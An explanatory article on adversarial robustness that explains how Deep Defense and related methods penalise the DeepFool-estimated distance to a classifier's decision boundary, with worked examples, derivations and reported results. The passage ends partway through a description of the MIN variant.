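# Training neural networks with the norm of an approximate minimal adversarial perturbation as a penalty

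## The distance to the decision boundary and the idea of penalising small ones

A perturbation-norm penalty is a term added to a neural network's training objective to make the network harder to fool. Image classifiers can switch their answer after a change to the image that a person would hardly notice. During training, an algorithm estimates the smallest change to each example that would alter the classifier's decision. The penalty is larger when this change is smaller, so training moves the weights towards values at which an attacker would need a larger change. Researchers developed the method for deep networks around 2018, mostly on image classifiers, as an alternative to adversarial training. That more common defence trains the network on inputs that an attack has altered.

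### Logits, the logit gap and the decision boundary

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, $z_1(x), \dots, z_K(x)$ for $K$ classes, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest one. If the true class is $y$, the logit gap is the score of the true class minus the best score among the others:

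$$g(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x).$$

The network classifies an input correctly when the gap is positive and incorrectly when it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the gap is zero, so that two classes tie. Running the network once shows which side of the boundary an input is on, but finding its distance to the boundary takes much more computation.

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss. The network turns its logits into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class. This loss depends only on the logits at the training input, so it does not directly measure the distance to the decision boundary.

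### Adversarial examples and how to measure a small change

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of the change. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual values, or the Euclidean length of the change. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. For example, a change of (−1.2, −1.6) to a two-number input has l2 norm 2 and l-infinity norm 1.6. A change with a small l2 norm can still alter a few pixels by a fairly large amount, while one with a small l-infinity norm can alter every pixel, but only a little. A distance is therefore hard to interpret unless its norm is given.

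Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how close the boundary lies for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network classified 95.25% of the images correctly. When an attacker could move each image by an l2 distance of 0.1, accuracy fell to 51.43%; at 0.25 it was 1.91%, and at 0.5 it was zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them shifts each by about 0.009, a little over two of the 255 brightness steps. A network adversarially trained at distance 0.5 classified 90.83% of the unaltered images correctly and 65.4% under attack at that distance. These figures come from 100 test images and an attack that can only overestimate the distance to the boundary, so the true accuracies under attack may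 be somewhat lower.

Paiton and colleagues looked for further directions towards the boundary, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. Along the tenth such direction, the ordinary network's accuracy still fell to 10.48% at distance 0.25. This is hard to reconcile with the early hypothesis that adversarial examples are isolated points, and it suggests that a defence has to move a whole region of the boundary.

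### The margin

The margin of an example is its distance, in input space, to the nearest point where the classifier's decision changes. For a correctly classified example it is the answer to a constrained minimisation:

$$d(x) = \min_{r} \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x + r) \le 0.$$

The $r$ that solves this problem is the minimal adversarial perturbation, $d(x)$ is its norm, and $x + r$ is the boundary point. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses this definition. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead requires the predicted label to change, whatever the true label is. The two definitions agree whenever the classifier is right. On a misclassified example, the first gives a margin of zero, because the zero perturbation already satisfies the constraint, while the second still gives a positive distance. A training loss has to specify how it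 treats these examples, since most examples are misclassified early in training.

For a deep network, solving the minimisation exactly takes too much computation, so in practice people work with bounds and estimates. The size of any change that fools the classifier is an upper bound on the margin, because the smallest such change can be no larger. A lower bound comes from the Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much the logit gap can change per unit of l2 distance. If the gap is $g(x)$, it cannot reach zero within a distance of $g(x)/L$. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites this result as the formal link between logits and robustness. A large gap alone does not guarantee a large margin, since $L$ may be large too.

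### A linear classifier worked through

The margin of a linear classifier has an exact formula. With two classes, a single function $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ is enough. Its sign decides the class, and its value is the logit gap when the true class is the positive one. For example, with $w = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$ and the input $x = (2, 1)$, the logit gap is $3 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 1 = 10$.

The gradient of $f$ with respect to the input is $w$, and its l2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. Moving the input straight against $w$ lowers the gap by 5 per unit of distance, and every other direction lowers it more slowly. The margin, which is the shortest distance to the boundary, is therefore 10/5 = 2. The perturbation is $-\frac{10}{25}(3, 4) = (-1.2, -1.6)$, and it moves the input to the boundary point (0.8, −0.6), where the gap is 3·0.8 − 4·0.6 = 0.

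In the l-infinity norm the attacker can move both coordinates by the same amount, so the gap falls by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit and the margin is 10/7, about 1.43. In general, the margin is the gap divided by the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of l2 is l2 itself, and the dual of l-infinity is the sum of absolute values.

Doubling the weights to (6, 8) doubles the logit gap to 20 and the gradient norm to 10. The margin is still 2, and the boundary has not moved. The cross-entropy loss, however, falls from about 0.00005 to about 0.000000002. A network can lower its training loss in this way without becoming harder to fool.

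A larger gap can even come with a smaller margin. With $w = (30, 40)$ and $b = -80$, the gap at the same input is 60 + 40 − 80 = 20, twice the original, but the gradient norm is 50, so the margin is only 20/50 = 0.4.

The literature uses the word "margin" for both quantities, which makes them easy to confuse. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, call the gap the logit margin, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) uses "class margin" for the one in the logits and "input margin" for the one in the input space. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, warn that "despite similar naming, the two are very different". They also mention a partial reason for optimism about ordinary training, which is a proof by other researchers that gradient descent on cross-entropy reaches the largest margin,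 but only for linear models.

In a deep network, the gradient of the logit gap with respect to the input (the input gradient) takes the place of $w$. The gap divided by the norm of this gradient is the linearised distance. It equals the margin only if the network behaves linearly all the way to the boundary. Otherwise it is an estimate that can be too large or too small.

### Forward and backward passes

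Training a network, attacking it and estimating its margin all require gradients, which are usually computed by backpropagation. The forward pass computes the logits from the input, layer by layer, and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass starts from a single number, such as the loss or the logit gap, and uses the stored values to apply the chain rule from the last layer back to the first. This gives the derivative of that number with respect to every weight and, if needed, every input value. In the linear example, the forward pass gives 10, and the backward pass gives a gradient of (2, 1) for the weights and (3, 4) for the input.

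*Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) refers to the "cheap gradient principle", under which computing the gradient this way takes at most a constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function, whatever the number of parameters. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a typical ratio of about 4 to 5. However, the stored values accumulate in memory. In the worst case, according to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), storage grows in proportion to the number of operations in the function.

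Passes are therefore a convenient unit of computation. An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass. An attack that computes the gradient at several successive points adds another forward and backward pass for each point before the weights are updated.

### Adversarial training at a fixed radius

The defence against which most others measure themselves fixes a distance in advance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that is now standard. With $\theta$ for the weights, $L$ here for the loss and $\varepsilon$ for the radius, it reads:

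$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the worst input within the radius, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the inputs the attack finds. Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves the input back whenever it leaves the allowed region. On CIFAR-10 the usual l-infinity radius is 8/255.

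In the linear example with an l2 radius of 1, the worst input is (1.4, 0.2), where the gap is 5, so the classifier is still right. With a radius of 3, the worst gap is −5. If the inner maximum is small enough for an example, no change within the radius can make the network misclassify it. PGD only approximates that maximum, so a small loss under PGD is evidence of robustness but not proof.

Ding and colleagues object to using a fixed radius $\varepsilon$. Too small a value leaves the network fragile, too large a value reduces accuracy, and the right value probably differs between examples because some images are more ambiguous than others. Fixed-radius training applies the same $\varepsilon$ to an example 0.1 from the boundary and to one 2 away.

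### Putting the perturbation into the loss

A perturbation-norm penalty fixes the outcome, a changed decision, and measures how far an input must move to reach it. The penalty is useful for training only if this distance depends on the weights in a way that gradient descent can use.

In *Deep Defense*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018) note that an attack that follows the network's gradients computes its perturbation from the input and the network's weights, so the perturbation is a function $r(x; \theta)$ with the same parameters $\theta$ as the classifier. If that function is differentiable except at isolated points, so is its norm. The norm can then be added to the loss alongside the classification term, and backpropagation can be used to adjust the weights so that the attack needs a longer perturbation. Yan and colleagues train for longer perturbations only on correctly classified examples. On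 misclassified examples they train for shorter ones, because moving the boundary closer to such an example also brings it closer to being classified correctly.

In the linear case, the margin is $w \cdot x / \|w\|$, so only changing the direction of $w$, not its length, can reduce such a penalty. For example, changing the weights from (3, 4) to (4, 2) keeps the gap at the input (2, 1) at 10, so a loss that depends only on the gap stays the same. But the gradient norm falls from 5 to about 4.47, which raises the margin from 2 to about 2.24. This is the largest margin possible with zero bias, because the boundary always passes through the origin, which is about 2.24 from the input.

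### Where the idea came from

Maximising the distance to the decision boundary in input space predates its use in deep learning. Support vector machines look for the widest gap between classes after mapping the data into a different feature space. In *Maximizing the Margin in the Input Space*, Akaho (2002) noted that the resulting margin can still be very small in the original input space. To increase it, Akaho's method approximates the curved boundary linearly, estimates the nearest boundary point, solves for new parameters and repeats.

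Deep networks still needed a quick method for finding short perturbations. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues posted in 2015 and presented at a conference in 2016, provided one by repeatedly moving the input to the boundary of a linear approximation of the network. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it took 220 milliseconds per image, compared with more than seven seconds for an earlier optimisation method, and found slightly shorter perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used it mainly to measure robustness. They also trained on the perturbed images but did not include the length of the perturbation in the loss.

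Three papers from 2018 use the margin in training. Yan and colleagues run several DeepFool steps and differentiate through all of them. Elsayed and colleagues use the linearised distance, which takes a single step, and apply it at hidden layers as well as at the input. Ding and colleagues search for the boundary point with a modified PGD attack and then minimise an ordinary classification loss there, which avoids differentiating through the attack. Elsayed and colleagues credit two earlier papers from 2017, by Matyasko and Chau and by Hein and Andriushchenko, with a similar linearisation.

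These groups disagreed about how well a defence can work when it relies on a local estimate. Yan and colleagues described their penalty as more precise than earlier regularisers, which relied on looser approximations. Ding and colleagues counted first-order estimates of the margin, including those of Elsayed and of Yan's group, among the methods that often measure it inaccurately, and wrote that such methods had "not achieved strong robustness so far".

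## Computing the perturbation with DeepFool steps

The penalty of Yan and colleagues is only as good a measure of the margin as the DeepFool steps that supply its perturbation.

### The step for two classes

Let $f$ be a differentiable function whose sign decides the class, and let $x^{(i)}$ be the point after $i$ steps, so that $x^{(0)}$ is the original input. A small move $r$ changes the value of $f$ to approximately $f(x^{(i)}) + \nabla f(x^{(i)}) \cdot r$. DeepFool looks for the shortest move that makes this approximation zero:

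$$\min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x^{(i)}) + \nabla f(x^{(i)}) \cdot r = 0.$$

The constraint requires $|\nabla f \cdot r| = |f|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|\nabla f \cdot r|$ is at most $\|\nabla f\|_2 \|r\|_2$, so $r$ must be at least $|f| / \|\nabla f\|_2$ long. It can be exactly that short only if it points along the gradient, which gives the closed form

$$r^{(i)} = -\frac{f(x^{(i)})}{\|\nabla f(x^{(i)})\|_2^2} \, \nabla f(x^{(i)}).$$

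This is the formula for the linear classifier, with the gradient at the current point in place of $w$. The length of the step is the linearised distance at that point. The whole algorithm is a loop around it:

1. Set $x^{(0)} = x$ and $i = 0$.
2. Run a forward pass at $x^{(i)}$. If the sign of $f$ differs from its sign at $x^{(0)}$, go to step 5.
3. Run a backward pass to get $\nabla f(x^{(i)})$, and compute $r^{(i)}$.
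4. Set $x^{(i+1)} = x^{(i)} + r^{(i)}$, increase $i$ by one and return to step 2.
5. Add up all the steps, multiply the sum by $1 + \eta$ and return the result.

The factor in the last line is the overshoot. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues include it because the loop often converges to a point on the boundary, where the label has not yet changed. They use $\eta = 0.02$, which makes the perturbation 2% longer. They also point out that the two-class loop is a form of Newton's method, which finds a zero of a function by following its tangents.

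### An example on a circle

For example, the function $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$ is positive outside the unit circle and negative inside it, so the circle is the boundary. The input (2, 0) has a margin of 1, its distance from the circle. The gradient of $f$ is $(2x_1, 2x_2)$, and the loop runs as follows.

| Step | Point before the step | Value of f | Gradient norm | Step length | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
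| 1 | (2, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | (1.25, 0) | 0.5625 | 2.5 | 0.225 | 0.975 |
| 3 | (1.025, 0) | 0.0506 | 2.05 | 0.0247 | 0.9997 |

The first step alone gives 0.75, a quarter less than the true margin. A penalty based only on the linearised distance would use this value. After two more steps, the total is within 0.0003 of the true margin.

However, the point never crosses the circle. Along the line from (2, 0) to the centre, $f$ curves upwards, so each tangent reaches zero before $f$ does and the next point is still outside. With exact arithmetic, the loop would continue forever in ever smaller steps. The overshoot ends it after three steps, when the lengthened perturbation has norm 1.0197 and moves the input to about (0.980, 0), where $f$ is −0.039. After two steps, the lengthened perturbation would have had norm 0.9945, which is just too short to cross the circle.

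An implementation therefore has to check the label at the lengthened perturbation, or stop when the steps become tiny or too numerous. The DeepFool implementation in the CleverHans library has settings for both stopping rules, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

### Many classes

With more than two classes, there is a separate boundary between the current class and each of the others. Let $c$ be the class that the network predicts for the original input. At each step, DeepFool computes two quantities for every other class $k$, the difference in scores and the difference in input gradients:

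$$f'_k = z_k(x^{(i)}) - z_c(x^{(i)}), \qquad w'_k = \nabla z_k(x^{(i)}) - \nabla z_c(x^{(i)}).$$

The linearised distance to the boundary with class $k$ is $|f'_k| / \|w'_k\|_2$. DeepFool picks the class $l$ for which this distance is smallest and moves to that boundary:

$$r^{(i)} = \frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_2^2} \, w'_l.$$

The loop stops when the predicted class is no longer $c$.

The nearest boundary need not belong to the class with the second-highest score. Suppose the current class leads class A by 1 and class B by 3, and the gradient differences have norms 0.5 and 3. Class A has the second-highest score, but its boundary is at distance 2 and class B's is at distance 1, so the step goes towards B. Choosing the class by logit gap alone would select A and double the estimated distance.

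The inputs that a linear classifier assigns to class $c$ form a region with flat faces, at most one for each other class, and a single DeepFool step projects the input onto the nearest face. In a deep network the faces are curved, so DeepFool computes a new flat approximation of them at every step, and the class it moves towards can change from one step to the next.

This choice adds computation to each step, because the algorithm needs an input gradient for each candidate class. If it differentiates the score differences directly, each step takes nine backward passes with ten classes and 999 with the thousand classes of ImageNet. The CleverHans version therefore has a setting for the number of classes to test. Testing fewer classes saves backward passes, but the algorithm can miss the nearest boundary.

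### The l-infinity version

The derivation works in other norms too, with the dual norm of the gradient in the denominator. If no entry of $r$ is larger than $t$, then $w \cdot r$ can change by at most $t \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $w$. It changes by that much only when every entry that matters has size $t$ and the right sign. The l-infinity step is therefore

$$r^{(i)} = \frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_1} \, \mathrm{sign}(w'_l),$$

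and DeepFool chooses $l$ by the smallest value of $|f'_k| / \|w'_k\|_1$. For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and input (2, 1), the step is (−10/7, −10/7). It moves the input to about (0.571, −0.429), which lies on the boundary.

The nearest class can depend on the norm. Suppose two classes both trail the current one by 1, with gradient differences (1, 1) for class A and (1.5, 0) for class B. In l2 the distances are about 0.71 for A and 0.67 for B, so B is nearer. In l-infinity they are 0.5 and 0.67, so A is nearer, because an l-infinity perturbation can change both coordinates by the maximum amount at once.

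For a general $l_p$ norm with $p > 1$, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use $q = p/(p-1)$ and divide by $\|w'_k\|_q$.

### When a single step is exact

One step gives the exact margin for any linear classifier. It can also do so for a network of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a single linear function plus a constant within each one.

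With two classes, a single step is exact if the nearest boundary point lies inside the same region as the input, because the boundary around that point is flat and the shortest path to it runs along the gradient that DeepFool has already computed. With several classes, this condition is not enough, because the flat boundary with another class, extended beyond the region, may appear closer than any real boundary. The step would then end at a point where the label does not change.

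A DeepFool step can land inside the starting point's linear region and still overestimate the margin. Suppose a network with a single input number uses a few ReLU units to compute $f(x) = 2 - x$ for $x$ above −0.5 and $f(x) = 5 + 5x$ below it. At $x = 0$ the value is 2 and the slope is −1, so DeepFool moves to $x = 2$. That point is in the same region, and $f$ is exactly zero there. But in the other direction, $f$ drops steeply below −0.5 and reaches zero at $x = -1$, so the margin is 1, while DeepFool gives 2.

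### What the returned norm measures

The norm of the returned perturbation is an upper bound on the margin if the perturbation changes the label, but it gives no bound if the loop runs out of steps first. On the circle, a loop that stopped after one step would return a perturbation of norm 0.75 (0.765 with the overshoot), which is below the margin.

The bound can be loose because the last step can overshoot the boundary. At (0.5, 0), inside the circle, $f$ is −0.75 and the gradient norm is 1, so the first step has length 0.75 and ends outside the circle at (1.25, 0). The label has changed, so the loop stops and returns a perturbation of norm at least 0.75, although the margin is 0.5. The excess grows for starting points nearer the centre, where the gradient shrinks towards zero. A search along the line between the input and the returned point would find the crossing at distance 0.5 from the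 input, but the basic algorithm does not include one.

The bound can also be loose because the path went in the wrong direction, as in the ReLU example, and a search along the line cannot correct that. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the multi-class algorithm as greedy, meaning that it takes the best step at each iteration without accounting for later ones, and they do not guarantee that it finds the minimal perturbation.

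In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) prove a weaker result for two classes. They assume that $f$ is smooth, that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, and that the gradient norm is at least $\zeta$ throughout a ball around the input that contains a boundary point. If the radius of the ball is below $(\zeta/\beta)^2$, the DeepFool steps converge to a point on the boundary, though not necessarily the nearest one. This condition is not necessary for convergence. The steps converge in the circle example, which just fails the condition because the smallest suitable ball has radius 1 and $(\zeta/\beta)^2$ is also 1. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks because their gradients jump between regions.

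### How many steps it takes

DeepFool usually changes the label within a few steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed fewer than three on their networks. *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019), a follow-up to Deep Defense aimed mainly at accuracy on ordinary images, reports one to three steps on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and three to six on ImageNet. Three steps were enough for every MNIST image with a small convolutional network, and six were enough for 99.63% of ImageNet images with ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network.

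In training, Yan and colleagues take at most six steps, which they say is usually enough to fool the network on nearly all training examples. The cap also limits the computation needed to differentiate through the steps.

The step counts for particular datasets come from baseline networks, before the penalty affected them. A more robust network may need more steps. On ImageNet, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that DeepFool used an average of 23 gradient computations per image on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 34 on an adversarially trained one. The number of steps is also a poor indicator of how closely DeepFool approximates the minimal perturbation, since the loop stops at the first point with a different label, however far away that point is.

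### How close DeepFool comes to the minimum

Later attacks found much shorter perturbations than DeepFool's, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had thought were good approximations of the minimal ones. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared DeepFool with five of these attacks and with their own, SuperDeepFool. The table gives the median l2 norm of each attack's perturbations. The last column is DeepFool's median divided by the smallest median of any attack.

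| Network | DeepFool | Stronger attacks | Ratio to the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.26 | 0.09 to 0.13 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.31 | 0.09 to 0.21 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 1.36 | 0.80 to 1.17 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, robust training | 5.31 | 1.26 to 3.34 | 4.2 |

The MNIST row is the least reliable. DeepFool changed the label on only 93.4% of those images, and another attack failed on almost all of them, so the range excludes that attack's median.

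The ratio for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report a DeepFool median of 0.19 for an ordinary network of the same architecture, without explaining why it differs from 0.26. SuperDeepFool's median in that comparison is 0.10, which gives a ratio of about 1.9. DeepFool's medians were 25%, 34% and 86% above SuperDeepFool's on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. They were about 60% above SuperDeepFool's on two robust networks under the l-infinity norm.

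A separate measurement supports the smaller norms. Paiton and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and fewer than 2% of the images survived a change of length 0.25. About half would have survived if the median margin were near 0.26. Their network was a different one, but the discrepancy is large.

DeepFool's perturbations are longer than necessary partly because its steps go too far. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues scaled the perturbations down and found that most still fooled a ResNet-18 until they were about a tenth shorter. In the comparison described above, adding a line search reduced DeepFool's median perturbation norm from 0.19 to 0.16. SuperDeepFool with the same search had a median of 0.09, so most of DeepFool's excess remained after the line search.

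The rest seems to come from the perturbation's direction. At the nearest boundary point, the perturbation must be perpendicular to the boundary and therefore parallel to the gradient there, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1. For DeepFool, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.89 on LeNet, a small early convolutional network, but 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a larger residual network. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees. The 2015 tests on CIFAR-10 used small networks, including a LeNet, which may be why DeepFool looked more accurate then.

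SuperDeepFool corrects the direction of DeepFool's perturbation. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, takes the gradient at the point reached, and keeps only the part of the total perturbation that lies along that gradient. It then restarts DeepFool from the shortened perturbation. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this took 25 gradient computations per image, against 14 for DeepFool and 90,000 for the older Carlini and Wagner attack. SuperDeepFool can still miss the minimum, as in the one-input ReLU example, where the correction changes nothing and it also returns 2. Every norm in the table is an upper bound on the minimum, so DeepFool may exceed the true minimum by more than the ratios indicate.

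Yan and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that stronger attacks estimate the margin more precisely, but considered them too computationally demanding for training. They justified using DeepFool instead by noting that networks trained against it also resisted Carlini and Wagner's attack better. This is evidence that the penalty moves the boundary in a useful direction, but it does not show that the norms are accurate. The penalty can work even when the estimate is two or three times too long, as long as weight changes that lengthen the estimate also lengthen the true margin. That condition is less certain to hold when DeepFool's path ends at a part of the boundary far from the nearest point.

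## Turning the perturbation norm into a training loss

DeepFool returns one perturbation per training example, so the perturbation norms must be combined into a single number to minimise. Their negative sum works badly as a loss, though it is the obvious choice. The losses Yan and colleagues built in 2018 and 2019 differ from it mainly in how much weight they give to examples near the boundary.

### The Deep Defense objective

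In 2018, Yan and colleagues trained networks to minimise

$$\sum_{k} L(\theta, x_k, y_k) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{k \in \mathcal{T}} R\!\left(-c\,\frac{\|r_k\|}{\|x_k\|}\right) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{k \in \mathcal{F}} R\!\left(d\,\frac{\|r_k\|}{\|x_k\|}\right).$$

The first sum is the ordinary classification loss. In the other two, $r_k$ is the DeepFool perturbation of example $x_k$, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of correctly classified training examples and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of misclassified ones. An example can move from one set to the other during training. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the whole penalty, and the positive constants $c$ and $d$ scale the norms in $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{F}$ respectively. $R$ is the shrinkage function, for which Yan and colleagues chose $R(t) = e^t$.

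Since $R$ is increasing, these signs mean that a larger perturbation lowers the loss for a correctly classified example and raises it for a misclassified one.

Dividing by $\|x_k\|$ expresses the perturbation's norm as a fraction of the input's norm. A perturbation of norm 1 counts as 0.1 for an input of norm 10 and 0.05 for an input of norm 20. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already measured robustness with this ratio. In 2019, Yan and colleagues dropped the division because the plain norm corresponds more directly to the margin, and averaged over the examples instead of summing.

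The change also affects the scale of $c$. On one MNIST network, the average relative norm was 0.111 and the average plain norm was 0.81, which implies inputs with a norm of about 7. Using $c = 25$ with relative norms is therefore similar to using $c = 3.4$ with plain norms.

Most of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments in 2018 used $\lambda = 15$, $c = 25$ and $d = 5$. Yan and colleagues used the penalty to fine-tune networks that already classified well, for five epochs (passes through the training data) on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10.

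### Examples that the network gets wrong

For a misclassified example, the nearest boundary may separate two wrong classes, and moving that boundary closer would not help. Yan and colleagues therefore aim the perturbation at the true class, so that its norm estimates how far the input is from being classified correctly.

*deepdefense.pytorch*, the code that Yan and colleagues released, has separate routines for correctly classified and misclassified examples. The routine for misclassified examples targets only the true label. At each step, it moves the input towards the boundary between that label and the class the network currently predicts, which may change between steps. It stops when the network predicts the true label. By default, both routines take at most five steps. The penalised norm includes the 2% overshoot.

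The formulas in the 2019 paper are a better guide to its loss than the text. The text says that correctly classified examples should get smaller perturbations and misclassified ones larger perturbations, but the loss does the reverse.

With two classes, the two penalty terms form one curve. Let $s$ be the relative distance to the boundary, positive for correctly classified examples and negative for misclassified ones. The penalty is then $e^{-5s}$ for negative $s$ and $e^{-25s}$ for positive $s$. Both equal 1 at the boundary, so the penalty is continuous there. Its slope changes from 5 to 25 in absolute value, so its gradient with respect to $s$ is five times as large just after an example becomes correctly classified as just before.

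The table shows the penalty and its slope, which determines how strongly an example affects training, at three relative norms.

| Relative norm | Correct: penalty | Correct: slope | Misclassified: penalty | Misclassified: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.61 | 15.2 | 1.11 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 2.1 | 1.65 | 8.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.17 | 2.72 | 13.6 |

Among misclassified examples, the farthest ones therefore have the most influence, and for very large distances the exponential can overflow. This could be a problem if some labels are wrong, since a mislabelled image can lie deep inside the region of another class. In 2019, Yan and colleagues trained on MNIST after replacing 55,000 of the 60,000 labels with random ones. The test error stayed below 10% with a version of the penalty that used a smaller $d$ and exceeded 40% without the penalty, which suggests that the problem is limited.

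Yan and colleagues kept $d$ fixed after finding that it had little effect on MNIST, probably because their networks were already accurate. LeNet classified 99.02% of the test images correctly before fine-tuning, so a batch of 100 training images probably contained about one misclassified example. $\mathcal{F}$ was much larger on ImageNet, where AlexNet (an early large convolutional network) misclassified 43% of the images, but Yan and colleagues raised $c$ to 500 and left $d$ at 5. At AlexNet's average relative norm of 0.003, the penalty's slope is about 110 for a correct example and 5 for a misclassified one, so the penalty acted almost entirely on the correct examples.

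### Why a linear shrinkage function fails

If $R(t) = t$ instead, the slope is the same for every correctly classified example, whether its relative norm is 0.02 or 0.2. Training can then lower the penalty without limit by pushing distant examples even farther from the decision boundary. If one example's relative norm falls from 0.02 to 0.01 while another's rises from 0.2 to 0.22, the linear penalty decreases, although a perturbation half as large is now enough to change the first example's prediction. With the exponential and $c = 25$, the same change raises the sum of the two penalties from 0.61 to 0.78.

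In 2018, Yan and colleagues reported that a linear $R$ made it hard to find a reasonable balance between robustness and accuracy. They attributed this to a few extremely robust examples dominating the penalty.

In 2019 they showed what the linear penalty does to a linear classifier. Let $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ with labels $y_k = \pm 1$, use plain norms, and set $c = d = 1$. DeepFool is exact here, so the norm for example $k$ is $|w \cdot x_k + b| / \|w\|$. For a correctly classified example, $|f(x_k)| = y_k f(x_k)$, and it enters the loss with a minus sign. For a misclassified one, $|f(x_k)| = -y_k f(x_k)$, and it enters with a plus sign. Both cases give the same expression, and the total penalty is

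$$-\sum_k \frac{y_k (w \cdot x_k + b)}{\|w\|}.$$

Scaling $w$ and $b$ together does not change this, so $\|w\|$ can be set to 1. If both classes have $m$ examples, the $b$ terms cancel. With $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the mean inputs of the two classes, what remains is

$$-m \, w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

The unit vector that minimises this points from one class mean to the other. The decision boundary is therefore perpendicular to the line joining the means, however the examples near it are arranged. Moving one example towards the boundary has the same effect on $w$ as moving a distant example by the same amount.

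Because the bias cancels, the penalty also doesn't constrain where along that line the boundary lies. Unequal class sizes make this worse. With 60 positive and 40 negative examples, raising $b$ by 1 lowers the penalty by 20, and only the classification loss prevents this from continuing until the classifier labels everything positive.

### What the exponential does

The slope of $e^{-ct}$ is $-c\,e^{-ct}$, so the weight of an example falls exponentially with its relative perturbation norm. With $c = 25$, an example with a relative norm of 0.02 gets $e^{25 \times 0.18} = e^{4.5}$, or about 90, times the weight of one with a relative norm of 0.2. Training therefore concentrates on examples whose predicted class a small perturbation can change.

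The constant $c$ sets the distance at which this happens. For an example at relative distance $t$, the weight $c\,e^{-ct}$ is largest when $c = 1/t$. Raising $c$ slightly above 25 would increase the weight of examples closer than 0.04 and reduce the weight of all the others. If $c$ is extremely small, all weights are nearly equal, as with a linear function. If it is extremely large, almost all weights are close to zero and the penalty has no effect. Yan and colleagues say that the method stops distinguishing between examples at both extremes.

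This also explains the use of $c = 500$ on ImageNet. The average relative norms were about 0.0030 for AlexNet and 0.0016 for ResNet-18, so $1/t$ is about 340 and 610. With $c = 25$, the weights on ImageNet would have been nearly uniform.

Elsayed and colleagues use a hinge instead of an exponential to reduce the influence of distant examples. The hinge has a constant slope up to a chosen distance and no effect beyond it.

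### Penalising only the smallest perturbations

Because the 2019 method aims mainly at accuracy on unaltered images, Yan and colleagues relied on Xu and Mannor's bound on the difference between a classifier's training error and its expected error on new data. Ignoring a term for the confidence level, the bound for $n$ training examples is $\sqrt{2K \ln 2 / n}$, where $K$ is twice the number of balls of radius $\gamma/2$ needed to cover the input space and $\gamma$ is any distance below the smallest margin in the training set. Increasing the smallest margin allows larger balls, so fewer are needed and the bound falls.

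For MNIST's 60,000 training images, the bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if $K$ is below about 43,000. Covering the 784-dimensional pixel space with small balls generally takes far more balls than that. The bound is thus a reason to care about the smallest margin rather than the average, but it does not predict an error rate.

Penalising only the single closest example in the whole training set would follow the bound most directly. However, the penalty would then have no gradient for nearly all examples, and Yan and colleagues found that training took much longer. They settled on a compromise within each batch, which they call MIN. A correctly classified example receives a penalty only if it meets two conditions:

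- its perturbation is the smallest in the batch among examples with the same true label;
- its perturbation is among the smallest 20% in the batch.

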